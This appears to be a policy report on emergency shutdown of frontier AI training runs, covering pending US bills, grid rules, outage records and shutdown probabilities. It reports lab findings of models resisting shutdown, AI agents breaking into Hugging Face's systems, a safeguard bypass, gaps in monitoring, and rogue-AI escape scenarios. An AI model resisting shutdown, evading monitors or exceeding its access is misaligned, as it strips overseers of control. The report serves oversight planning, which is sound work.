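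One clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would apparently prevent the Energy Secretary from cutting a cluster's power for that reason. It could also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, unless Congress changed that bill to refer expressly to section 8. The clause would protect developers from improvised orders, but other departments could not step in if the Commerce Department were slow to act.

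### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By early December, members of Congress had three competing proposals to regulate frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service.

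Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in what happens before an emergency:

- The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
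- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards.

The power to block a release does not by itself allow the government to stop training. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting a federal testing center limit how fast a model's capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing it. If the center capped a training run's computing power, the developer would have to stop the run at the cap. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

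According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary would not have the full inspection system that might reveal when a halt was needed.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could still create a shutdown power of its own. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI.

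The Trump administration already controls some model releases without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach official. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the approach a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it or said clearly which models it covers. Developers may cooperate with such a system, but it is weak support for an emergency order that a developer contests.

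### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers focus on access to the European market. The Commission could perhaps demand changes to a model's development to reduce risk, but the Act doesn't explicitly let it switch off a training run, especially one in another country.

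China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service that breaks the law. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they don't directly cover a training run. The Chinese government probably has more practical control than these rules provide, because it owns the country's main grid companies and has broad influence over technology firms.

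Both systems mainly regulate what companies offer to users. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS describes a similar emphasis and finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a framework might include a shutdown plan, but that would not by itself give an official the authority to use it.

### Making shutdown plans a condition of grid connection

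Governments could also change grid rules to help with AI emergencies. Before a new AI data center receives a large grid connection, they could require its operator to show that it has a working shutdown procedure, including a way to turn off its backup power. They could also require the operator to state whether the site will be used for frontier training and which other services would stop if it shut down.

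An AI safety or cybersecurity agency separate from the grid operators could check a data center's plans before the utility connected it, much as an electrical inspector approves a new building before it receives power. In an emergency, that agency would decide whether a shutdown was necessary. The utility and the site's staff would carry it out, but grid operators would not need to judge whether a model was dangerous.

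Parts of this arrangement already exist or are planned. In Texas, SB 6 makes a utility prepare to disconnect a large customer before connecting it. PJM's planned registry would record where new large sites are and how they get their power. Quebec's public utility, Hydro-Québec, has special terms for cryptocurrency miners that let it make them cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. So a utility can treat one kind of computing differently from others and agree on interruptions in advance.

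The approach has serious weaknesses. Developers could avoid it by building their own power plants, moving abroad, splitting a training run across several sites or describing it as ordinary cloud computing. A shutdown could also disrupt hospitals or banks that used the same data center. Governments might abuse the disclosure rules for surveillance or to favor certain companies, and energy regulators might not want the job or might lack the legal authority to do it.

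For these reasons, grid conditions could supplement direct oversight of AI developers but not replace it. They would be most useful for very large sites that depend on the public grid. The cheapest first step would be to find out which sites have a shutdown procedure and who controls it, since this would help under any of the other proposals.

### How long would a decision take?

The table gives rough estimates of the time between a warning and an order to stop. They exclude the time needed to notice the danger and to carry out the order.

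| Route | Steps before the order | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An alert, then a check for a false alarm | About an hour under OpenAI's targets |
| Owner of the site | Staff recognize an emergency | Minutes for a fire; hours or days for a disputed AI risk |
| Grid operator | A power shortage, with the legal authority already in place | Minutes |
| Energy Department | A request from the grid operator, then approval | Hours to days |
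| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, a report and consultation with other officials | Days to more than two weeks |
| FRONTIER Act, without advance notice to the developer | A preliminary judgment by the Secretary of Commerce | Hours to days |
| FRONTIER Act, after an outside assessment | A referral within 72 hours, then the Secretary's judgment | One day to a week |

The grid operator's disconnection time applies only to power emergencies. PJM would have no clear authority to disconnect a site in response to a warning about a dangerous model, however quickly it could do so.

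The long estimate for the AI Kill Switch Act comes from its 15-day deadline for companies to report an incident to the government. Homeland Security could act sooner if it learned of the incident another way. A company could appeal within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent organization to assess their models. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have up to 72 hours to tell the Secretary. If it took the full 72 hours and the Secretary took another 24, four days would pass before the order. If cutting the site's power then took 90 minutes, that would be less than 2% of the total time, so a faster method would make little difference unless the decision also became much faster.

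The Secretary would not have to wait for a referral. An official with convincing evidence could issue a provisional order the same day, or call the developer and ask it to stop. A call would be faster, but stopping a developer that refused would require an enforceable order.

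## Does the record of outages show that an emergency shutdown would work?

The record of outages is strong evidence that people could stop one data center, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a dangerous AI model in time and keep it stopped. An accident can cause an outage just by disabling some equipment for a while. In an emergency shutdown, people would also have to recognize the danger, reach every site involved and prevent a restart.

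The optimistic argument is that a deliberate shutdown should almost always succeed. A training run needs electricity and cooling at every moment, and no program, however intelligent, can run on a chip without power. Data centers have batteries, generators and spare chillers to protect them from accidents, but a squirrel, a cold spell or a badly placed sensor can still shut one down. A deliberate shutdown should be more reliable, because the people who run the site know where the power comes in, can disable the backup before they cut the grid supply, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

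The record of outages is convincing evidence that an emergency shutdown would work at a single site whose staff want to turn it off. But it doesn't show how reliably a site would stop on demand, just as a car's occasional stalls don't test its brakes. Outage statistics give the number of unplanned stops per year, not the share of planned stops that succeed.

When applied to a dangerous model, the argument also needs several premises that have little to do with power or cooling. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. The same warning applies to a chain of events meant to prevent a catastrophe.

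| Premise | How the outage record bears on it |
|---|---|
| The run depends on sites that people can identify | Supports it for the largest sites |
| People can stop those sites together | Supports it for one site, but not for several |
| The stop lasts | Undermines it |
| Someone notices the danger and gives the order in time | Leaves it untested |
| No usable copy of the model runs elsewhere | Leaves it untested |
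| The system does not work against the stop | Leaves it untested |

### Finding the right sites

A frontier cluster is hard to hide, because it draws so much power and satellite images show its construction.

However, people can know where the buildings are without knowing what runs in them, as the unanswered questions about the Abilene outage show. The developer's staff would know what is running, but a government that wanted to stop a run without the developer's help might not.

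The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, has studied what such a halt would require. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They rated tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers as technically ready. Chips with secure features for verifying their location remotely got the lowest rating, meaning that no working prototype existed.

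### One site out of five, or all five

Most accidents stop only one site. The July 2026 fault in Virginia affected dozens of data centers, but it only moved them onto backup power. No publicly reported accident appears to have stopped every site of a training run spread across several.

Suppose a run uses five sites, and the staff at each have a 0.9 probability of stopping it before some deadline. If the outcomes are independent, then

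P(at least one site stops) = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999,

P(all five sites stop) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Which figure matters depends on what the run needs to continue.

| Sites stopped by the deadline | Probability | When this figure matters |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.999% | The run cannot continue without every site |
| At least four | 92% | The run needs at least two sites to continue |
| All five | 59% | The run can continue at any one site, or the aim is to leave no copy of the model running |

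A synchronous run that cannot drop a failed site belongs in the top row, at least until someone restarts it at the remaining sites. A loosely coordinated run of the kind Douillard and colleagues tested belongs in the bottom row. With the same staff and switches, an emergency shutdown would almost certainly stop the synchronous run but would have little better than an even chance of stopping the loosely coordinated one. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five sites, the shutdown at each site would need to succeed about 98% of the time.

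The independence assumption is probably wrong, because the sites are likely to share some causes of failure. If one remote-control program handles all five, a defect in it could block every shutdown at once, much as a shared program caused both generator controllers to fail in Google's London outage. Every site could also be affected if an executive cannot be reached or a court suspends the order. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on shared infrastructure.

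Even a small shared risk changes the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a problem that leaves all five sites running, and that otherwise each site stops independently with a probability of 0.947. Each site still has a 90% chance of stopping overall, but the chance that none stops rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 20. The chance that all five stop also rises, from 59% to 72%, because failures to stop are now concentrated in fewer shutdown attempts.

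Success at one site can also make failure at another more likely. If one small team, like the technicians restarting chillers in Sydney, had to visit all five sites, time spent stopping one would leave less time for the others. However the outcomes at the sites are related, a 90% chance of stopping each one means that the chance of stopping all five is between 50% and 90%, and the chance of stopping at least one is between 90% and 100%.

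Cancelling the job in software is an extreme case of a shared cause, since one command would probably stop the run at every site or at none. Operators could try this first and have staff at each site ready to cut the power if it failed. If the command works 90% of the time, staff have a 59% chance of cutting the power at all five sites, and the two methods fail independently, the chance of stopping all five sites is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.59, or about 96%.

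All these results depend on the assumed figure of 0.9, and nobody has published a measured one. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a post by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months as a drill. Similar drills at training sites could measure the success rate, but slowly. It would take about 29 consecutive successes to be confident that the rate was above 90%, because a site with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing that many drills in a row. Five sites with two drills a year each would need almost three years, and longer if they shared so much equipment that their results were not independent.

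### Why accidental stops do not last

After an accident, the operator starts repairs at once, and the training run can then resume from a checkpoint. Even the cold-weather failure at Abilene lasted only days. The record therefore shows that the industry is good at restarting, whereas a long suspension requires keeping the data center shut down.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a dangerous AI system from neutralizing it. Containment stops the incident from getting worse, for example by shutting down the data center. Neutralization removes the threat. If people lift the containment before neutralizing the system, they face the same threat again.

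For incidents that don't involve a hostile system, such as several AI systems triggering one another, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset. If a system is working against its operators, he thinks people should keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A typical outage is more like the circuit breaker, except that the operator only has to find out why the power or cooling failed and has no reason to examine the model.

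A government order in 2026 kept two models offline for more than two weeks without cutting power. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12 to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending with the worldwide return of Fable 5 on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

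This is better evidence than any outage that a stop can be both fast and lasting. But it depended on Anthropic obeying the government even though it disputed the government's reasons. The order also dealt with access to finished models, so Anthropic kept the weights and could presumably continue training other models.

### Noticing the danger and acting on it

A power cut stops a cluster whether or not anyone has noticed a problem with the model, so outages don't show whether anyone would notice one. A chip can switch itself off when it gets too hot, but no sensor measures how dangerous a model is. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. According to the study, detection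 relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Anthropic's monitors missed some simulated attacks, and they have other known gaps. According to Axios, the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic, which has since fixed some of them.

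Officials may not know which system to shut down, even when an incident is obvious. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez writes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an official with full authority to switch off the responsible cluster would not have known which company to call.

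In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer writes that shutdown by humans works well only if people correctly judge that a system should be off and then act on that judgment. Even if they know about the danger, they might be tempted to leave the system on because it is useful.

People sometimes fail to act even when they have nothing to gain by waiting. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that people need to know in advance that stopping the machine is their job. Even airline pilots,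 who are trained to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, do so in only about 3% of such cases.

Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents in which AI caused harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. This is weak evidence that an emergency shutdown of a training run would fail. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes, fraud or biased decisions, and two language models classified the incidents. A database of harmful incidents will also miss many cases in which someone stopped a system before it did harm.

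Governments have begun to practice the shutdown decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise tested the participants' decisions but did not test any equipment.

### When copies exist elsewhere

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, but running a copy takes far fewer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so two servers could hold the model with room to spare. Shutting down every large training site could therefore stop the training run while copies of the model kept running elsewhere.

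Copies of a model can end up elsewhere for ordinary reasons. A developer keeps backups, and it may also place its models in several cloud companies' data centers or publish the weights. Someone could also steal the weights. The developer may even lose track of a copy, as OpenAI did with the checkpoint it overlooked after the Hugging Face incident.

In an appendix on emergency shutdown, Barnett and colleagues consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems confined to data centers. If a system has spread widely to personal computers and other machines, they think shutdown would be much harder and might not be technically feasible. Finding all the hardware it was using could be "effectively impossible".

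They therefore want to prevent copies from spreading. Their suggestions include better security for weights, limits on publishing the most dangerous models, and identity checks at the cloud and financial services that a rogue system might use. They also suggest making models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be harder to use, but in 2025 they rated this as far from ready.

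MIRI's confidence about data centers applies to the technical task, not to whether governments are prepared for it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon, in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee carried by openparliament.ca, described an off switch as a set of technical, institutional and legal capabilities that countries still have to build.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, is much more pessimistic, but his RAND paper starts from a harder case. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat. He then looks for measures that would have global reach and that the United States could carry out quickly and alone:

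- Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space might damage electronics, but the effect is uncertain. They would also do enormous harm to infrastructure that people depend on and could provoke a nuclear war.
- A global internet shutdown would be very hard to achieve. It would disrupt essential services and could contain the AI but not remove it.
- Special AI programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. They are speculative and might themselves escape control.

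Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be a reliable solution. He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing such a situation from arising.

His paper explicitly leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so it is not evidence that they would fail. He says these measures are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy. The MIRI and RAND papers are therefore compatible. Both imply that shutdown is realistic while a model is confined to a few known sites, but may not be after the model has spread.

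Stopping the training run would still be worthwhile if copies of the weights existed elsewhere. It would prevent the developer from making that model more capable, and anyone with a copy would need their own large cluster to continue the training at the same pace.

### The off-switch objection

Another objection is that a sufficiently capable AI system would not let people switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Conitzer quotes, imagines a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody designed it to value its own survival, because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal.

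A developer who plans to watch a model and switch it off if it becomes dangerously capable may act too late. Conitzer points out that by the time people recognize the risk, the system may already be able to prevent its own shutdown. A system that could plan well would also have reason to act before anyone decided to stop it.

Ordinary outages can't refute this, because none is known to have involved a system that was trying to stay on. Laboratory tests offer more direct evidence. Perez cites one study in which some models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs, and a benchmark with more realistic scenarios, where the rate was about 16%. The tests show that resistance is possible, but Perez cautions that they can't show how common it is in real use.

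The coffee argument explains why a system might have an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the system would also need a way to avoid it. A model in training might be unable to affect a circuit breaker that a person opens by hand, even if it had a strong incentive to keep the breaker closed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the incentive itself depends on a system's design and constraints, so a capable AI need not resist.

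Some people think AI's dependence on hardware makes shutdown manageable. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes one group's proposal to stop a dangerous AI by physically controlling its hardware. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for businesses, argues that shutting down a data center would be effective because nearly all AI currently runs in them. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical limits that no system can get around.

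The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would cut the power before the system gained control of other resources. If they cut it while the system still depends on a few sites and cannot interfere with the controls there, its intelligence does not help it. If the system gains other resources before anyone notices, cutting the power may no longer stop it, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail in this way. Outages provide evidence about how quickly equipment can stop, but not about how early people would detect the danger.

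Conitzer's own proposal is to give an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. The developer would put an off switch just beyond a deliberately weak barrier. A system capable enough to be dangerous would get past the barrier and turn itself off. If a system could not get past it, it would do useful work as its second choice. Conitzer acknowledges many ways this could go wrong. For example, the developer might strengthen the barrier and turn the system back on.

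### False alarms and the cost of stopping

If dangerous runs are rare, most alarms will be false even with good monitoring. Suppose one run in 1,000 becomes dangerous, and monitors detect 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. Among 10,000 runs, the monitors would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms would be correct.

Stopping could still be the right decision. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *D* is the damage that a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping, a stop is worthwhile on average when

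*pD* > *C*.

At the $2 per H100-equivalent-hour assumed earlier, six hours of computing at a site the size of Abilene cost about $12 million. If the threatened damage is $1 billion, a six-hour pause is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1.2%, so an 8% chance easily justifies it. A 90-day suspension costs about $4.4 billion at the same rate, so an 8% chance would justify it only if the threatened damage were more than about $53 billion.

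These figures leave out deaths, which are harder to price, and they overstate the cost if the developer can use the chips for other work. But they support a simple policy of pausing briefly on weak evidence and requiring stronger evidence for a long suspension.

Cutting off a service that people use can do much more harm. An emergency shutdown of a shared data center could disrupt banking, as Google's London outage did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centers. Where the two kinds of computing share a building, it suggests unplugging only certain AI chips.

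A-Team Insight's *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds* describes an amendment before the British parliament that would let regulations give a minister last-resort powers to shut down either data centers or the AI systems they host. The government had not endorsed it. Stopping an individual AI system would spare the data center's other users only if operators could quickly separate its equipment from theirs.

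The order against Anthropic's models shows how hard it can be to agree whether an alarm is false. Anthropic argued that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that the government had shown no harm. Perez writes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding, although the order affected a service with hundreds of millions of users. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein believes the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it.

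Frequent false alarms can also weaken the shutdown system, because AI developers might respond by raising their alarm thresholds or requiring more approvals. Some data center owners reacted similarly by designing their facilities without an emergency power off button. People can also abuse a switch that is too easy to use. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

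False alarms pose the greatest risk when the response is most drastic. Gruetzemacher's highest level of response, a widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He thinks it should generally not be automatic and would require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. He also recommends making essential services better able to survive a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one when necessary.

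## Is compute becoming harder to stop?

AI sites are probably becoming harder for outsiders to stop, mainly because many new ones are planned with their own power plants. It is less clear whether accidents will stop them less often, since some companies are adding backup power while others are building quickly with whatever equipment they can find. Neither trend necessarily prevents operators from switching a site off.

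### Rules that keep data centers on the grid

The load transfer in Virginia in July 2026 was the third in PJM's territory in two years. PJM quoted David Souder, who directs its system operations, as calling this "unsustainable". NERC had already issued its most serious kind of alert in May because sudden drops and swings in computing demand left grid operators little or no time to respond (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). Both organizations sent proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

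PJM's proposal would set ride-through requirements for computing sites of at least 50 MW. Egan and Choi presented these main limits in September:

- A site must run normally while the grid's frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and must stay connected for up to 299 seconds somewhat outside that range.
- If the voltage drops too far, the site may briefly reduce its demand, but it must return to more than 90% of the earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering.
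- Cooling equipment may disconnect if the voltage falls below 35% of normal.

PJM wants the rules to take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would get at least a year.

NERC's proposal is mostly about information and communication. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kilovolts or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes an August draft that would require owners to tell grid planners how their equipment responds to faults and how they expect to use their computers. Owners would also have to install recorders and obey grid operators' instructions.

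The NERC standards do not specify how long a site must ride through a fault. *Project 2026-02 Outreach* (Wharton, 2026) explains that such limits need more technical work, which NERC left for a second phase starting in 2027.

Texas already has binding limits, which the state's utility commission approved on July 9, 2026, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Some industrial customers argued that ERCOT had no authority to impose them.

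| Grid voltage, as a share of normal | How long a site must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

The voltage dips in Virginia in 2024 each lasted less than 0.07 seconds, so a site that met the Texas limits would have stayed connected through each one. The rule also bans schemes that disconnect a site just because several dips have occurred. A site whose equipment cannot work without such a scheme must still stay connected through at least six dips in 90 seconds. The July 2026 fault caused six dips in about 81 seconds.

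Sites already running by November 14, 2025 are exempt, as are many that had signed connection agreements by then. The exemption probably covers much of the Abilene campus.

These rules should make accidental shutdowns slightly rarer. In the earlier example, a site with four serious grid disturbances a year had an outage every 25 years on average. If the rules let it avoid using its backup in three of the four, it would have one every 100 years on average. But the rules let cooling equipment drop out during a deep voltage dip while the computers keep running. Voltage dips disabled the cooling in the Sydney and Dutch outages, so the rules only partly address that kind of failure.

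A deliberate shutdown would work much as before. The rules govern how a site reacts to faults, and an owner can still turn off the computers.

### On-site power plants and batteries

*Bypassing the Grid*, by the market research firm Cleanview, reports that connecting an American data center to the grid can take as long as seven years. Cleanview identified 46 data centers that plan to build their own power supply, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, roughly 30% of all planned data center capacity in the United States. Nearly 75% of the planned on-site equipment would burn natural gas, according to Axios' *The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (2026). Thomas, Cleanview's chief executive, gives an updated count of 59 sites and about 90 GW in *Bypassing the Grid*. Global Energy Monitor found that proposals for American gas plants tied to data centers nearly doubled in six months.

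Most of these plants do not exist yet. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (March 2026) reported that data centers worldwide had 2 GW of on-site gas power in operation and about 114 GW planned. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts 5 to 13 GW of on-site capacity by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Nebius, for example, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey. Seven of the nine batches of computing capacity it has promised Microsoft depend on that plant.

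Some of the on-site plants may also be temporary. S&P Global puts the full cost of on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers typically pay for grid power. It expects on-site plants to meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030, but says most sites will eventually move to the grid.

A utility cannot stop a data center that has its own power plant just by disconnecting the site from the grid. The site's staff can still shut the plant down, but another company may own the plant, which adds one more organization to call in an emergency.

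On-site power could also make accidental shutdowns more common. Suppose a site without a grid connection needs ten gas turbines, and each is out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. With two spare turbines, the site would be short of power about 2% of the time, or seven days a year. With four spares, it would be short about four hours a year. Spares would not help if the gas supply failed. Donnellan and colleagues say it is unclear how resilient such plants will be, especially when data center owners rather than power companies run them.

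Large batteries can keep a site running longer after it loses other power. S&P Global (2026) says their main uses include smoothing AI loads and reducing reliance on diesel backup. It also reports that Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 GW of energy storage contracts to help power one Oracle data center.

A battery of that size with four hours of storage would hold 5.6 gigawatt-hours, enough to run an entire 1.2 GW campus for more than four and a half hours. By comparison, the batteries in the Strasbourg fire lasted an estimated 20 minutes. Staff would need a quick way to disconnect the battery if it were on site, but if it were on the utility's side of the connection, disconnecting the site from the utility would also cut off the battery.

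### Hardened sites and computers in orbit

Donnellan and colleagues see a trend towards more resilient AI training sites, such as those with Tier III designs, but give no figures for it. The trend makes financial sense, because a day offline at a site the size of Abilene wastes about $49 million worth of computing at the price assumed earlier. Sites that also run finished models for customers have a further reason to avoid outages, because customers notice them immediately.

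The strikes on Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf in March 2026 gave companies a reason to protect data centers against attack as well as accidents. Thicker walls or underground halls could make it harder for outsiders to force a shutdown, but an operator could still switch off the computers inside.

Computers in orbit would be a bigger change. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, and SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. Solar panels would power them, so no utility could cut them off, and no one could reach a breaker. The operator would have to shut them down by radio. As a fallback, the chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received authorized messages, as in Nitzberg's proposal.

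Orbital clusters are unlikely to replace the largest sites on the ground soon. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts to its chips, matching the IT power at Abilene would take more than 8,000 satellites.

### Fast construction and strained grids

404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a skilled builder can finish a data center in under a year, while the new power plants needed to supply it could take a decade. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

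The rush has led to some improvised power supplies. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes generators strapped to semitrucks and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships. Even purpose-built plants may struggle, because AI loads change quickly. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* warns that meeting these swings reliably can stretch the technical capabilities of on-site gas plants.

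Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, and transformers are in short supply, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Donnellan and colleagues report that some owners have bought used equipment, or substitutes from suppliers with no track record in data centers. They link these purchases to several failures and incidents, which they do not identify.

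The grid has less capacity to spare. PJM (2026) says new power plants and transmission lines are lagging behind demand. Data centers use almost as much power in spring and fall as in summer, which makes it harder to take other equipment out of service for maintenance in those seasons. PJM expects up to 30 GW of large computing loads by 2030, on top of the roughly 10 GW it serves now. A strained grid could force data centers onto backup power more often, and the backup could fail at each switch.

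Larger sites also concentrate the risk of failure. A failed substation at a gigawatt campus can stop more computing than several older data centers contained. This concentration makes a deliberate shutdown easier because people have fewer sites to reach, but training a model across several campuses removes some of that advantage.

Much of this fragility comes from haste, so it may decrease as shortages ease and owners replace temporary equipment. Better backup systems will probably stay for many years. Accidental shutdowns at each site may therefore become rarer in the long run, but the evidence is weak because nobody has published good failure statistics for AI sites.

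### How long would a cluster run if people stopped tending it?

A frontier training run would probably stop within days or weeks if nobody maintained the site or the grid, although a small part of the cluster might keep working much longer. No one has published a test of this, but failure rates from past runs allow a rough estimate.

Chips would fail slowly. During the 54 days of Llama 3's training on 2,048 servers, faulty chips and chip memory caused 220 interruptions. If each of these had permanently disabled a server, the cluster would have lost about four servers a day, or 0.2% of the total. The number still working after *t* days would then be

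*N*(*t*) = 2,048 × e^(−0.002*t*).

Half of the servers would still work after about 350 days. Many faults clear after a restart, so the real losses could be slower. Losses could also be faster, because the calculation leaves out network equipment and one fault in a newer rack could disable more than eight chips.

How soon training stopped would depend mainly on the software. ByteDance keeps four spare machines for a job that uses 1,024. At the same failure rate, the job would use up the spares in about two days, and the next failure would stop it unless it could run on fewer machines. A job that can do this, called an elastic job, could continue for months if chip failures were the only problem.

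Running a finished model needs even less hardware. Two servers can hold a model with a trillion weights, and by the formula above, two of the 2,048 servers would still work after more than nine years. The true time would be shorter because old equipment fails more often, but the chips would probably outlast their power and cooling.

Cooling systems depend heavily on repairs, because a spare chiller is useful mostly for giving staff time to fix a broken one. Suppose a building needs four chillers and has five, and each breaks once every two years on average. If staff repair each breakdown within three days, two chillers will be out at the same time about once every 24 years. Without repairs, the second breakdown comes after an average of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 years, or about 11 months.

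Many failures would require people to intervene much sooner than that. Technicians in Sydney had to climb onto roofs to restart chillers, staff in the Netherlands switched pumps to manual control, and staff in London restored power through a standby feed. Without these workers, the outages could have continued indefinitely.

If the grid failed and no trucks delivered diesel, a data center could run out of fuel within a day. Turning off 95% of the load could stretch a 12-hour supply to about ten days, if fuel use fell in proportion. A gas plant depends on its pipeline, and a large turbine's combustion parts typically need inspecting after running for around 8,000 hours, or 11 months.

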